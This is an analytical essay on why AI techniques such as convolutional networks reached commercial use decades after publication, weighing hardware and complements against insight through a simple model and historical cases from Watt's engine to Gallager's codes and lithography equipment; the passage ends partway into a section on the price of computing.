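# Why known AI techniques reach the market late: missing parts or missing understanding

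## What has to be in place before a technique is deployed

Many artificial intelligence (AI) techniques first came into regular commercial use years or decades after they were published. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a convolutional neural network trained to read handwritten digits from the US mail. Deep networks came into general use only after 2012, when a much larger network of the same family won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. People who know this history well disagree about why this took 23 years. Some say that cheap computing and large collections of data were not yet available, and others say that researchers needed the time to learn how to make such networks work.

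A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units. Each unit takes a weighted average of its inputs and passes on a number that depends on the result. A network for reading digits takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The weights, also called parameters, determine the answer, and nobody sets them by hand.

Training is the search for good weights. The program starts with random weights, runs the network on an example whose answer the researchers know, and adjusts every weight to make the right answer slightly more probable. It repeats this over many examples. LeCun's team trained on 7,291 of 9,298 scanned samples from a post office in Buffalo, New York, according to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*. Inference means running the finished network on new inputs,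 with the weights fixed. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody uses the product.

Backpropagation calculates how to adjust the weights in a neural network. Starting at the last layer, it computes whether a small increase in each weight would move the output towards the right answer, then uses the chain rule of calculus to work back, layer by layer, to the input. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, explains that in the 1960s nobody knew how to train networks of several layers efficiently, because changing a weight in the middle has complicated effects on the output. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation in 1986. A convolutional network also applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can detect a pen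 stroke wherever it appears.

### Terms

A *technique* here means a published method, such as training a network by backpropagation, whether or not anyone can yet use it profitably. An *insight* is knowledge of how to make the technique work, which includes the principle behind it, the practical recipe, and the knowledge that it will be worthwhile at a larger scale than anyone has tried. *Deployment* is regular commercial or operational use, which excludes laboratory results and demonstrations. The *delay* is the time from publication to deployment.

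The delay depends on the job. American banks used LeCun's networks to read cheques from the mid-1990s, according to the Nobel Committee for Physics in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), so the delay there was about six years. In speech recognition, Hinton told the University of Edinburgh (2024) in an interview, two of his students had a laboratory result in 2009 and Google had a product on Android phones by 2012. Recognising ordinary photographs took until after 2012. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* objects to treating 2012 as the turning point, because convolutional networks had already won a contest in recognising traffic signs in 2011.

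Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, a study of chip-making equipment, use two more terms from research on business strategy, components and complements. The maker builds components into the product, while the user has to add complements before the product is of any use. The distinction does not depend on which firm manufactured the item. In their example of the electric car, the battery is a component and the charging station is a complement.

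For AI, the *enabling components* are mainly processors, training data and sensors. *Complements* include reorganised work, communication networks and maps. The same kind of input can be either. Labelled images are a component when a vendor uses them to train a cheque reader before selling it, but sales records are a complement when a customer has to clean them up before a forecasting program will run.

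Adner and Kapoor distinguish performance "as developed" from performance "as used". An electric car's battery and design determine how far it can go on a charge, which is its performance as developed. Its performance as used also depends on whether the driver has anywhere to recharge. Similarly, a cheque reader with an excellent laboratory score may still be worth little to a bank that has no scanners and no routine for handling the cheques the reader rejects.

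### The latest-date model

Suppose that a technique needs four things, and that each becomes good enough on some date and stays that way. Deployment then happens on the latest of the four dates:

T = max(Th, Td, Tu, Tc)

Th is the date for hardware, Td for data, Tu for understanding (the necessary insights) and Tc for complements. The requirement that arrives last is the *binding requirement*. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) applies the same logic to breakthroughs in computer science. By the Anna Karenina principle, as the paper calls it, one missing factor is enough for failure, however good the others are.

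Take an invented technique, published in 1960. The dates below are made up.

| Scenario | Hardware | Data | Understanding | Complements | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1978 | 1969 | 1973 | 1980 | 1980 |
| Hardware ten years earlier | 1968 | 1969 | 1973 | 1980 | 1980 |
| Full understanding at publication | 1978 | 1969 | 1960 | 1980 | 1980 |
| Complements one year earlier | 1978 | 1969 | 1973 | 1979 | 1979 |
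| Complements ten years earlier | 1978 | 1969 | 1973 | 1970 | 1978 |
| Complements and hardware ten years earlier | 1968 | 1969 | 1973 | 1970 | 1973 |

Having the hardware ten years earlier would not have brought deployment forward, and neither would complete understanding on the day of publication. Supplying the complements ten years early would have, but only by two years out of twenty, because deployment would then have had to wait for the hardware. If hardware and complements had both arrived in 1980, supplying only one of them early would have saved no time.

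### Where the model breaks down

In the model, each requirement has its own date. In practice, requirements can partly replace one another, since a better method needs less hardware to reach the same result. Suppose that at publication a task needs 4,096 times more arithmetic than a customer can afford, a gap of twelve doublings. If affordable computing doubles every two years, hardware alone would close the gap in 24 years. If researchers also halve the arithmetic the task needs every four years, the gap closes in 16 years, with eight doublings from hardware and four from better methods. Because hardware and methods close the gap together, neither has a separate date to use as Th or Tu in the formula.

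Economists have a standard way to express how far one input can stand in for another, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies it to AI research. With two inputs K and L of equal weight, output is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. When ρ is negative, a fixed supply of one input puts a ceiling on output. With K held at 1 and ρ at −0.2, output can never pass 32, however much L grows. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, Y shrinks to the smaller of K and L, which is the all-or-nothing logic of the latest-date model. At zero or above there is no ceiling. Much of the disagreement over hardware and insight could be restated as a disagreement about ρ, although Forethought's formula describes the output of research and says nothing directly about dates of deployment.

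The requirements also affect one another. People need affordable hardware to run the experiments that produce insight. John Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 units. He also tried 100, but that was too many for his computer, according to Davour (2024) in *They used physics to find patterns in information*, the popular account of the physics prize that Hopfield shared with Hinton. In the University of Edinburgh interview, Hinton remembers a machine in the early 1970s with 64 kilobytes of memory for about 40 researchers, on which one of his small networks ran for hours. Researchers in that position learn slowly, so when a historian later finds that "understanding came last", a hardware shortage may have caused the delay.

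The same difficulty affects current estimates. In *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that algorithms improve three- to fourfold a year, while research labour grows 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. He treats how much labour and hardware each contribute to that improvement as the key open question. If hardware drives most of it, even a perfect measurement of "progress from better methods" would partly reflect growth in hardware.

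A new technique also has to beat whatever people already use, so the standard it must meet can change. Adner and Kapoor describe a race in which the older technology may keep improving while the newer one waits for its complements. By Hinton's account, the speech networks of 2009 were only slightly better than the existing systems. If those systems had been slightly better, there would have been no obvious reason to replace them with the same networks on the same hardware.

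### Three meanings of "explains more"

Given all this, the claim that hardware explains more of a delay than insight does (or the reverse) can mean at least three things.

It can mean that hardware was the last requirement to be met. This reading fits the latest-date model and is the easiest to check against a chronology, provided the requirements have separate dates.

It can mean that hardware contributed most of the improvement between publication and deployment. In the example with twelve doublings, hardware clearly contributed more, a factor of 256 compared with 16 from better methods. But the largest contributor need not be the binding requirement. Computing might improve a millionfold and be ready years before anyone collects the data.

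It can also mean that an early supply of hardware would have shortened the wait most, which is a counterfactual claim. In the same example, a discovery at publication that cut the necessary arithmetic 64-fold would have halved the wait from 16 years to 8, even though methods contributed less than hardware in the original version. A 64-fold fall in the price of computing would have saved the same eight years, so the answer depends on which of the two anyone could have supplied at the time. A chip industry is harder to bring forward than an idea, though an idea nobody has had is not readily available either. Hooker, who argues for the importance of hardware, concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines.

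### The two positions

One argument for missing parts is that the technique itself changed little before it was widely adopted. Hooker points out that most of the algorithmic pieces of deep learning were in place by 1989, yet wide acceptance took about three more decades, and she attributes the gap "in large part" to incompatible hardware. General-purpose processors move data through a narrow channel between processor and memory, so they are poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications that neural networks consist of. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers built for video games, do many such calculations in parallel. Understanding AI notes that a network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 had eight layers and 60 million parameters but few differences in design. On this account, LeCun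 could not have trained the larger network in the early 1990s because the chips and labelled images it needed did not exist.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) attributes a general form of the argument to several prominent AI researchers and commentators. Its central premise is that once processing power on the scale of the human brain is cheap, people will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades. This implies that insight follows hardware after a fairly predictable delay.

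Those who stress insight reply that for much of the period researchers did not know how to train deep networks, and many had stopped trying. The Nobel Committee for Physics writes that training densely connected networks of many layers "seemed out of reach" to many in the field. It credits the change in the 2000s to new methods, above all Hinton's procedure for training one layer at a time before adjusting the whole network. Mistaken beliefs also played a part. Hinton says that people assumed for many years that training would get stuck in poor solutions, and never tested whether it did. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher, writes in Communications of the ACM that he was among the sceptics who, before 2012, did not expect neural networks to compete with hand-designed methods. He attributes that year's result to a combination of technical innovations, large labelled datasets and computing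 power.

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, gives the broader version of this reply. He observes that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He wrote that two years before the contest of 2012, and progress since then has weakened it as a description of the field. He argued that some discoveries have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year cannot replace 1,000 working for ten. He also described a difference that could help to tell the two positions apart. The first working systems should sit close to the limit of what researchers can afford if hardware arrives last, but they will have computing power to spare (a *hardware overhang*) if insight arrives last, because hardware will have gone on improving in the meantime.

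Hinton's recollections support both sides. In a 2019 interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed on VoiceTube, he says that he and his colleagues blamed their algorithms for the disappointments after backpropagation, when "it was mainly a question of scale". That supports the case for missing parts. But he adds that they did not really know this at the time, which supports the case for missing understanding, because knowing that a technique will work well at larger scale is an insight by the definition above. A defender of the parts position can answer that the computers of 1990 were not powerful enough for anyone to find this out.

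## Earlier technologies that waited for parts, and some that did not

People's memories alone are not enough to establish whether the computers of 1990 were too weak to show what neural networks could do. There is better evidence for some older technologies. Historians usually attribute their delay to one missing part, and in a few cases someone has since built the machine to the standards of its time, or found a letter showing that it ran before the part was available.

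### Watt's condenser and Wilkinson's boring machine

In a Newcomen engine, the standard mine pump of the eighteenth century, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston down into the vacuum. The water also cooled the cylinder, so the engine burned a lot of coal reheating it at every stroke. In 1765 James Watt, who made instruments for Glasgow College, realized that if the steam condensed in a separate vessel, connected to the cylinder by a pipe, the cylinder could stay hot while the vessel stayed cold.

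This design needed a much closer fit between piston and cylinder. Newcomen had closed the gap with a leather seal under a layer of water, but the water would not last in a cylinder that was always hot. According to *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021), part of a history of steam power, the boring machines of the day could not produce the fit Watt wanted. The cutting blade followed any irregularity in the casting, and its weight made it cut more from the bottom than from the top.

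The Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles describes the consequences in *Lives of Boulton and Watt*. The Carron ironworks made Watt the best cylinder it could, but he laid it aside as useless. In September 1769 he finished a trial engine at Kinneil, near Edinburgh, with a cylinder 18 inches across. He packed the piston with cork, oiled rags, old hat and horse dung, but it still leaked. Then in 1775 the ironmaster John Wilkinson supplied a cylinder that was accurate to within the thickness of a shilling. He had bored it with a cutter on a rigid bar supported at both ends. According to *Cast iron boring bar and boring head*, the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for a bar thought to come from Wilkinson's works, the engine's success depended entirely on this accuracy.

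If Wilkinson's first cylinder did arrive in 1775, Watt already had a working engine without it. Kinneil House's *250 years since James Watt headed south* (2024) quotes a letter that Watt wrote to his father on 11 December 1774, saying that the engine "is now going" and does much better than any other yet made. This was the Kinneil engine, which he had taken apart in May 1773, shipped to Birmingham and put together again. *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* also dates the first success on a large scale to the end of 1774.

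Watt might have had a working engine even earlier. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* cites the economist F. M. Scherer, who argued in 1965 that Watt's design could probably have worked with Newcomen's seal. With that seal, it would have used less coal than a Newcomen engine but more than the engine Watt eventually sold. If Scherer is right, the missing part delayed only the more efficient engine that Watt, a perfectionist, was willing to accept.

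Watt was also short of money and time. After his business partner died, he gave up his shop, became a surveyor, and worked on the engine in his spare time. John Roebuck, the founder of the Carron works, took on £1,000 of Watt's debts in return for two-thirds of the invention, but went bankrupt in 1773. Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer, acquired Roebuck's share. Watt moved to Birmingham in May 1774, and the engine was running about six months later. This sequence suggests that Watt was waiting largely for a solvent partner and competent metalworkers. Smiles attributes the delay mainly to poor workmanship, because Watt never lost confidence in the engine's principle and blamed the mechanics available to him at Carron.

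Wilkinson's machine mattered more for the commercial engines that followed. An early one, for Bloomfield Colliery, had a cylinder 50 inches across, and a badly bored cylinder of that size would have leaked far more than the one at Kinneil. Smiles quotes Boulton asking for a dozen cylinders at once, in sizes from 12 inches upwards. The firm had sold forty engines by 1780 and more than 400 by 1800. Accurate boring was probably the limiting requirement for making large engines in quantity. But the wait for it accounts for perhaps a year or two of the eleven years between the idea and the first commercial engines in 1776. More time would have been saved if Boulton had become involved earlier than if Wilkinson's machine had been available earlier.

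### Babbage's engines

Charles Babbage designed his difference engines to calculate mathematical tables by addition alone. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, have gaps of 3, 5 and 7, and the gaps always grow by 2. A machine that stores the last square, the last gap and the constant 2 can produce the next square with two additions. Polynomials of higher degree need more columns of stored numbers, but the procedure is the same. Babbage's later Analytical Engine, which he described in 1837, was a programmable, general-purpose machine.

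Babbage completed neither the difference engine nor the Analytical Engine. The British government spent about £17,000 on the first difference engine, and work stopped in 1833 after a dispute between Babbage and his engineer, Joseph Clement. According to Hooker, who gives the usual explanation, Babbage had trouble getting parts for the Analytical Engine made precisely enough, and the technology to realise his ideas arrived only with the electronics of the Second World War. By then his work had been forgotten, so others had to rediscover the stored program and conditional branching.

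The Science Museum in London tested the claim about precision. Between 1985 and 1991 a team under the curator Doron Swade built the calculating section of Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler machine that Babbage designed in the late 1840s. It has about 4,000 parts and works to 31 digits. The team measured surviving parts from Babbage's projects. It used modern machine tools but made the new parts no more precisely than the old ones. It also had to correct some mistakes in the drawings and clear many jams. The engine worked in 1991, and the museum added the printer in 2002.

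Swade concluded that Victorian engineers could have made the parts accurately enough. In *The Cogwheel Brain* (2000), he looks for other causes of the failure, including the quarrel with Clement, the cost, and the government's loss of patience with an inventor who kept proposing new machines. Machines built in Babbage's lifetime also support Swade's conclusion. Clement assembled a working portion of the first engine in 1832, and it still runs. In Sweden, Georg and Edvard Scheutz read about Babbage's project and had a smaller difference engine built by 1853, which they sold to an observatory in the United States. Their engine was less refined than anything Babbage would have accepted and needed careful handling, but it printed tables.

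The parts explanation can still be defended. The museum's parts were made on computer-controlled machines, whereas Clement's workmen had to make thousands of nearly identical wheels with a lot of hand finishing. They could make precise parts in 1830, but these cost more than the Treasury was willing to keep paying, and deployment required affordable ones. The reconstruction also provides no evidence about the Analytical Engine, a much larger machine that nobody has built in full.

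Weak demand may have been the more basic problem. Only one copy of the Scheutzes' engine was made, for the General Register Office in London. Tables calculated by clerks were evidently good enough for most buyers, and better gear-cutting would not have changed that.

### Langley's engine and the Wrights' controls

Benedict Evans's essay *Not even wrong* uses powered flight as an example of a technology that waited for a part. Hiram Maxim, who worked on flying machines in the late nineteenth century, claimed to have solved everything except the engine. He could not get enough power from a steam engine light enough to fly, a problem the petrol engine later solved.

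The 1903 attempts at powered flight are a good test, because the side with the better engine lost. Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the War Department. His assistant Charles Manly had developed Stephen Balzer's design into an engine that produced about 52 horsepower and weighed about 200 pounds. Wilbur and Orville Wright's engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds, so Langley had nearly four times as much power per pound of engine. His aircraft, the Aerodrome, fell into the Potomac on 7 October and again on 8 December. The Wrights flew on 17 December, and the longest of their four flights that day lasted 59 seconds.

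The Wrights understood how to control an aircraft. They thought of it as like a bicycle, which stays up because the rider keeps correcting it, while most of their rivals wanted an aircraft that would keep itself level. The Wrights twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and produced more lift, which rolled the aircraft and let the pilot bank into a turn. While testing their gliders, they found that the side with more lift also had more drag, which pulled the nose away from the turn. In 1902 they added a movable rudder to counteract this, and they practised in hundreds of glides before they fitted an engine. Langley's pilot had no way to control roll and had never flown before.

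The Wright brothers' other research reduced the engine power they needed. In 1901, after finding that the standard figure for calculating lift, from the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton, was about 50 per cent too high, they tested about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel. They worked out that a propeller is a wing moving in a circle, and carved propellers that turned about three-quarters of the engine's power into thrust. They then calculated that roughly 8 horsepower would be enough. When engine manufacturers turned them down, their mechanic Charles Taylor built an engine in about six weeks. Better knowledge of wings and propellers had partly substituted for a more powerful engine, and this kind of substitution between methods and hardware undermines the latest-date model.

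Langley's failure does not prove that control was his problem, because the Aerodrome never stayed in the air long enough to show whether Manly could steer it. Langley blamed the catapult that launched it from a houseboat, and others have blamed its weak frame. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss made short hops in the restored aircraft, and the Smithsonian took them as vindication. It withdrew the claim in 1942 because Curtiss had altered the aircraft so much.

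In July 1894 Maxim's steam-powered machine, which weighed about three and a half tons and had two engines of roughly 180 horsepower each, lifted off its track and broke the guard rail meant to hold it down. It had nearly three times as much power per pound of aircraft as the Wrights had nine years later. Maxim could not have flown far, because a steam engine that light would soon have run short of water. But he had enough power to take off and no tested way to control the machine in the air. Langley's unmanned steam models flew for more than half a mile in 1896. That same year Otto Lilienthal, the most experienced glider pilot in the world, who steered by shifting his weight, died after a gust upset his glider.

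The engine was good enough for a short flight by 1903, and perhaps by 1894. It became the main constraint again when people wanted to carry passengers and cross seas. Evans calls the Wright aircraft a breakthrough of principle with an obvious route to improvement, and notes that Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel only six years later.

### Gallager's codes

Low-density parity-check codes, which correct errors in digital messages, are the closest of the five cases to a neural network because their main physical input is computation. Robert Gallager described them in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1960, in a paper in 1962 and in a book in 1963. They came into wide use about forty years later.

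A parity check requires a chosen set of bits to contain an even number of ones. If noise flips one bit, every check that includes it fails. A code is a list of these checks, which engineers write as a matrix H, and a sequence of bits x is a valid message if Hx = 0 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. "Low density" means that each check covers only a few bits and each bit belongs to only a few checks, however long the message is.

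That sparseness allows a simple decoding procedure. The receiver starts with a probability that each bit is a one, based on the noisy signal. For each check, it estimates each bit from the current probabilities of the other bits in that check. It then combines the estimates for each bit from all the checks that include it, and repeats these steps until every check is satisfied or it stops without success.

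A rough calculation shows why nobody sold this decoder in 1962. Suppose a block has 10,000 bits, half of which carry the message, and each bit belongs to three checks, giving 30,000 links between bits and checks. Each round requires two new numbers per link, or 60,000 in total, so fifty rounds require three million. A large computer of the time did about 100,000 arithmetic operations a second. Even at one operation per number, which is optimistic, it would have taken 30 seconds to recover the 5,000 message bits. That is about 170 bits a second, whereas satellite television needs tens of millions.

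Engineers chose other codes that needed less computation to decode, and most of them forgot about Gallager's. Michael Tanner generalised the idea in 1981, but few people noticed. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which also relied on exchanging estimates repeatedly. They came close to the Shannon limit, the maximum rate for sending data reliably over a noisy channel. Within about three years David MacKay and Radford Neal had rediscovered Gallager's codes, run them at lengths Gallager could not have simulated, and found that they performed almost as well as turbo codes. Other researchers then improved the designs by letting some bits take part in more checks than others. The second European standard for satellite television adopted the codes in 2003, and standards for fast Ethernet, Wi-Fi and the data channels of 5G followed.

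Hardware explains most of this delay, since no improvement in understanding would have put a decoder in a 1965 television. But a workstation of the late 1980s did about a million operations a second, so at the same optimistic rate it could have decoded the block in a few seconds. That is too slow for a product but fast enough for a researcher to discover that the codes were excellent. Researchers could have run this experiment some years before anybody did, and the success of a rival method that worked in a similar way prompted them to run it. Until then, they had not realized that the technique would be worthwhile. This missing insight accounts for perhaps five to ten of the forty years, and more if one includes the later improvements in design.

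### Videophones and virtual reality

AT&T demonstrated its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began a commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970. At $160 a month, it attracted only a few hundred subscribers. In *Timing Technology*, the essayist Gwern Branwen concludes that the early videophones were not good enough, recalling how his aunt used FaceTime in 2012 to talk to her daughter half a continent away. He rejects the view, repeated for decades, that the Picturephone showed engineers do not understand customers, who would not want to tidy up before answering the telephone.

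His evidence rules out the strongest version of the customer story, that people would never want video calls. It cannot show that quality was the obstacle, because several things had changed at once. FaceTime was free, it ran on a phone his aunt already owned, and her daughter had one too. A subscriber in 1970 paid a large monthly fee for a Picturephone and had almost nobody to call on it. Other users are a complement that no improvement to the device itself would have supplied. Habit also seems to have played a part. He jokes in the same essay that Zoom entered a market where Skype had a 15-year head start and most people still avoided video meetings when they could.

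Oculus ran a public fundraising campaign for its Rift virtual reality headset in 2012, and Facebook bought the company for more than $2 billion in 2014. In a remark that *Timing Technology* quotes, its founder, Palmer Luckey, claims that the obstacle "was not technical". He says someone could have built the Rift for a few thousand dollars in the second half of 2007, and for about $500 by the middle of 2008, but nobody was paying attention.

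Nobody built a headset from 2008 parts to test the claim, and a founder has reasons to prefer an explanation in which the missing part was his own attention. The claim also depends on which headset he means. The first kit that Oculus shipped, in 2013, was for developers, and its coarse screen made some users feel sick. The consumer version, which went on sale in 2016, had a much sharper display and needed a powerful graphics card. A Rift built in 2008 would have been a promising prototype rather than a consumer product.

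Even if Luckey's claim is true, it covers only four or five years. Branwen traces the idea of virtual reality to the 1950s, more than half a century before displays and computers were adequate. Evans places the headsets of the 1980s and 1990s in the same category as early pocket computers. In his view, people could have predicted that cheaper chips would eventually make them useful, but the sensible response was to work on something else for twenty years. By Luckey's figures, the price of a headset fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds within about a year. If so, people began overlooking virtual reality almost as soon as they could afford it, after a much longer period when it was too expensive.

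### Ten generations of chip-making equipment

These five stories are a poor sample because people tend to tell the interesting ones. Adner and Kapoor avoided this problem by studying every new generation of lithography equipment that reached the market between 1972 and 2009. This equipment prints circuits on silicon by shining light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive material, called a resist. The light source and lens are components of the machine, while the mask and resist are complements that the chip maker supplies.

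The two researchers interviewed 32 industry experts, in interviews averaging about two hours, and combined the interviews with sales figures and technical specifications. All ten new generations could print finer detail than the equipment they competed with, and the customers were well informed and wanted finer detail. Yet some took over in two years and others never did.

Their explanation depends on whether the new machine needed masks and resists that did not yet exist, and whether the old machine could still improve. The combinations give four regimes. The table shows how many years passed from a generation's first sale until its annual market share overtook that of the equipment it challenged. G-line and I-line are wavelengths of light from a mercury lamp, and DUV stands for deep ultraviolet, with its wavelength given in nanometres. Immersion machines put liquid between the lens and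 the wafer.

| Regime | New masks and resists needed? | Old machine could improve? | Predicted pace | Years to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative destruction | Few | Little | Fastest | Proximity 2, projection 2, G-line 5, DUV 193 immersion 4 |
| Robust coexistence | Few | Much | Intermediate | I-line 7 |
| Resilience illusion | Many | Little | Long wait, then a sudden switch | E-beam never, X-ray never |
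| Robust resilience | Many | Much | Slowest | DUV 248 11, DUV 193 11, DUV 157 never |

DUV 248 shows how the mechanism works. The machines went on sale in 1988, but existing resists could not absorb enough energy at the shorter wavelength. Chemists had to develop a new kind, in which the light starts a reaction that then amplifies itself. Conference papers about the problem peaked in 1994, and sales took off as the number of papers fell. Meanwhile the old I-line machines improved. The smallest detail a machine can print is

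resolution = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ depends largely on the mask and resist. A new kind of mask reduced k₁ enough for I-line machines to print details of 350 nanometres where they had previously stopped at 500. The newcomer therefore had to beat a competitor that had improved by 30 per cent while it waited.

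The speeds come out in the predicted order. Transitions with no obstacle took about three years, the one with a strong incumbent took seven, and those with both obstacles took eleven or failed. But the evidence is thinner than "ten out of ten" makes it sound. The intermediate category has only one case. The predicted sudden switch did not happen for E-beam or X-ray, because G-line machines replaced the old equipment before the problems with either were solved. Adner and Kapoor answer that the speed of this replacement shows how fragile the old equipment had been, which is reasonable but is not what they had predicted. E-beam was also too slow for mass production, and better resists alone would not have fixed that, because it drew patterns with a beam of electrons and could take ten hours per wafer.

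A more serious problem is that a delay can itself cause some of the improvement that is supposed to explain it. The paper measures the old machine's room for improvement by comparing the best old model on sale when the new generation appeared with the best old model sold afterwards. If the new generation is late for some other reason, manufacturers have more time and more incentive to improve the old one, which then appears to have had great potential all along. According to the paper, this happened when DUV 193 ran into trouble with its resists. The industry moved research effort back to DUV 248, and its planned limit went from 250 nanometres to 150 and then 130.

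The ratings for masks and resists also involve judgement. Adner and Kapoor counted trade-journal articles about mask and resist problems and classed a generation as difficult if its count exceeded the average of 4.6. G-line was easy by that measure, but their 2007 article in Solid State Technology, *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, describes its challenges as significant and says they included developing a new resist. The article also gives slightly different times, such as one year for proximity printers and twelve for DUV 248, but the general order is the same. *Right Tech, Wrong Time* (Kapoor and Adner, 2016) recommends the scheme to managers as a way to anticipate change, which means they would have to make in advance ratings that the study made partly in retrospect.

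A shortage of parts in one industry can be a shortage of understanding in the industry that supplies it, so which was missing depends on whose delay one is describing. A company selling DUV 248 machines was waiting for a resist, which it saw as a component of someone else's production line, while the chemists did not yet know how to make one.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two American government bodies paid for studies of where useful technology comes from, and got opposite answers. The Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight, which Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson summarised in the journal *Science* in 1967. Teams of engineers examined 20 weapon systems and identified about 710 "events" that had made them possible. They classed 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only two events, or 0.3 per cent, came from basic research with no application in view.

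The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned the other study from the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, known as TRACES, appeared in 1968. It traced five innovations to their origins: magnetic ferrites, the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. About 70 per cent of the roughly 340 events in these histories were basic research, 20 per cent were research with a practical aim, and 10 per cent were development work.

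Much of the difference comes from the starting dates. Hindsight looked back about twenty years, to 1945. TRACES looked back fifty years and sometimes further, and found that basic research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, with about 90 per cent of it complete ten years before. A study that begins in 1945 takes Maxwell's equations and quantum mechanics as given. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged this, and accepted that undirected science had been immensely valuable over fifty years or more.

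The starting date cannot account for the whole gap, as a made-up example shows. In 100 events with the proportions that TRACES found, 70 would be basic research. Suppose that 60 of those 70 happened before 1945 and all the other events happened later. A study starting in 1945 would find ten basic events among the remaining 40, or 25 per cent. That is much less than 70 per cent, but still about eighty times Hindsight's figure.

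Hindsight and TRACES also reached different results because they counted different things. For Hindsight, an event was a piece of work that its teams could connect to a specific improvement over the previous generation of weapon. That rule includes a new transistor in a guidance system but excludes a theory that both generations relied on. Hindsight also sorted scientific work by its purpose, so a fundamental discovery made on a project with a military aim counted as directed research. TRACES looked for the significant steps toward an innovation, usually in publications, which favour scientists over engineers. The choice of cases biased each study in the same direction as its definitions. Hindsight studied weapons, which combine many incremental improvements, while TRACES included the electron microscope, which is almost a physics experiment sold as a product.

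A history of neural networks can be manipulated in the same way, deliberately or not. A count of events that starts in 2006 will consist largely of graphics processors, image collections and software libraries, with some improvements in training methods. One that starts in the 1940s will include the artificial neuron, the perceptron, backpropagation and the convolutional network, and hardware will be less prominent. The balance between parts and ideas also depends on whether each new processor or each paper counts as an event. No such count shows how much sooner deployment would have come if any one event had happened earlier.

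### The inventions that are missing from the histories

All five cases here ended with a working product or, for Babbage, a working replica and an electronic successor. TRACES chose five successes, and Hindsight chose weapons that the military had developed. Choosing cases this way produces survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that passed a selection. Suppose a hundred techniques are waiting for cheaper computing, and ten of them succeed once it arrives. A historian who studies only those ten will find that cheaper computing preceded every success. It would be wrong to infer that cheaper computing brings success, because the other ninety techniques also had it and did not take off.

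*Timing Technology* makes the related point that success looks inevitable afterwards because people forget the similar projects that failed. Evans applies this to predictions. Critics laughed at the Wright brothers' aircraft, but they also laughed at many things that deserved it, so ridicule doesn't predict whether a technology will succeed or fail. He contrasts the aircraft with the Bell Rocket Belt of the early 1960s, which flew for 21 seconds. To fly for half an hour, its pilot would have needed almost two tonnes of fuel on his back. Engineers knew this at the time and could foresee no part that would help. A list of technologies that "waited for parts" leaves out the Rocket Belt because the parts it needs still don't exist.

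Adner and Kapoor's study is the least affected, because it includes three generations that never took over. But it starts from the first commercial sale, so it omits ion beam and electron projection, two technologies that companies abandoned in the laboratory. A second selection bias affects the whole subject. People write about long delays because they are surprising, so techniques that went from publication to product in two years rarely appear, and nobody asks which of their requirements came last.

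In Babbage's case and the Wrights', the part usually blamed for the delay turned out to have been good enough at the time. A reconstruction showed this for Babbage, and a comparison with a rival showed it for the Wrights. Researchers can check whether neural networks were really missing a part by running an old program on a new computer, which is much cheaper than the Science Museum's reconstruction. These histories also suggest that a shortage of parts and a lack of attention can follow one another, as they did with Gallager's codes, so a delay of several decades is unlikely to have a single cause.

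The five cases are poor evidence for how much of the delay in AI came from missing parts and how much from missing understanding. Computing has become steadily cheaper for decades, so a neural network that failed one year could be tried again a few years later on a better machine. Watt could not count on such steady improvement, and the next advance in boring might have come in a year or in thirty. The cause of a mechanical failure also tends to be visible, whereas a flawed method, too little data and too little training can all give a neural network the same disappointing score. Most of the cases concern whether a machine would work at all, and offer less evidence about customers who have to reorganise around it, as factory owners did when they adopted the electric motor.

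In AI, neural networks can be compared with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to stored facts and were the focus of most researchers until the mid-1980s. Hooker points out that symbolic systems had better tools, because the field's leading programming languages suited logic far better than neural networks. Much of the specialised hardware did too, including that of Japan's fifth-generation computer project. The price of general-purpose computing then fell enormously for both approaches, but symbolic systems did not regain their lead.

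## How the price of computing holds a technique back

Cheaper computing does not help every technique equally, because the total bill depends on both the price of computing and how much of it the technique needs. Customers compare that bill with what the result is worth to them.

### The affordability condition

Let p be the price of one arithmetic operation, N the number of operations a job takes, and V the most a customer would pay for the result. The technique is affordable once

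p × N < V

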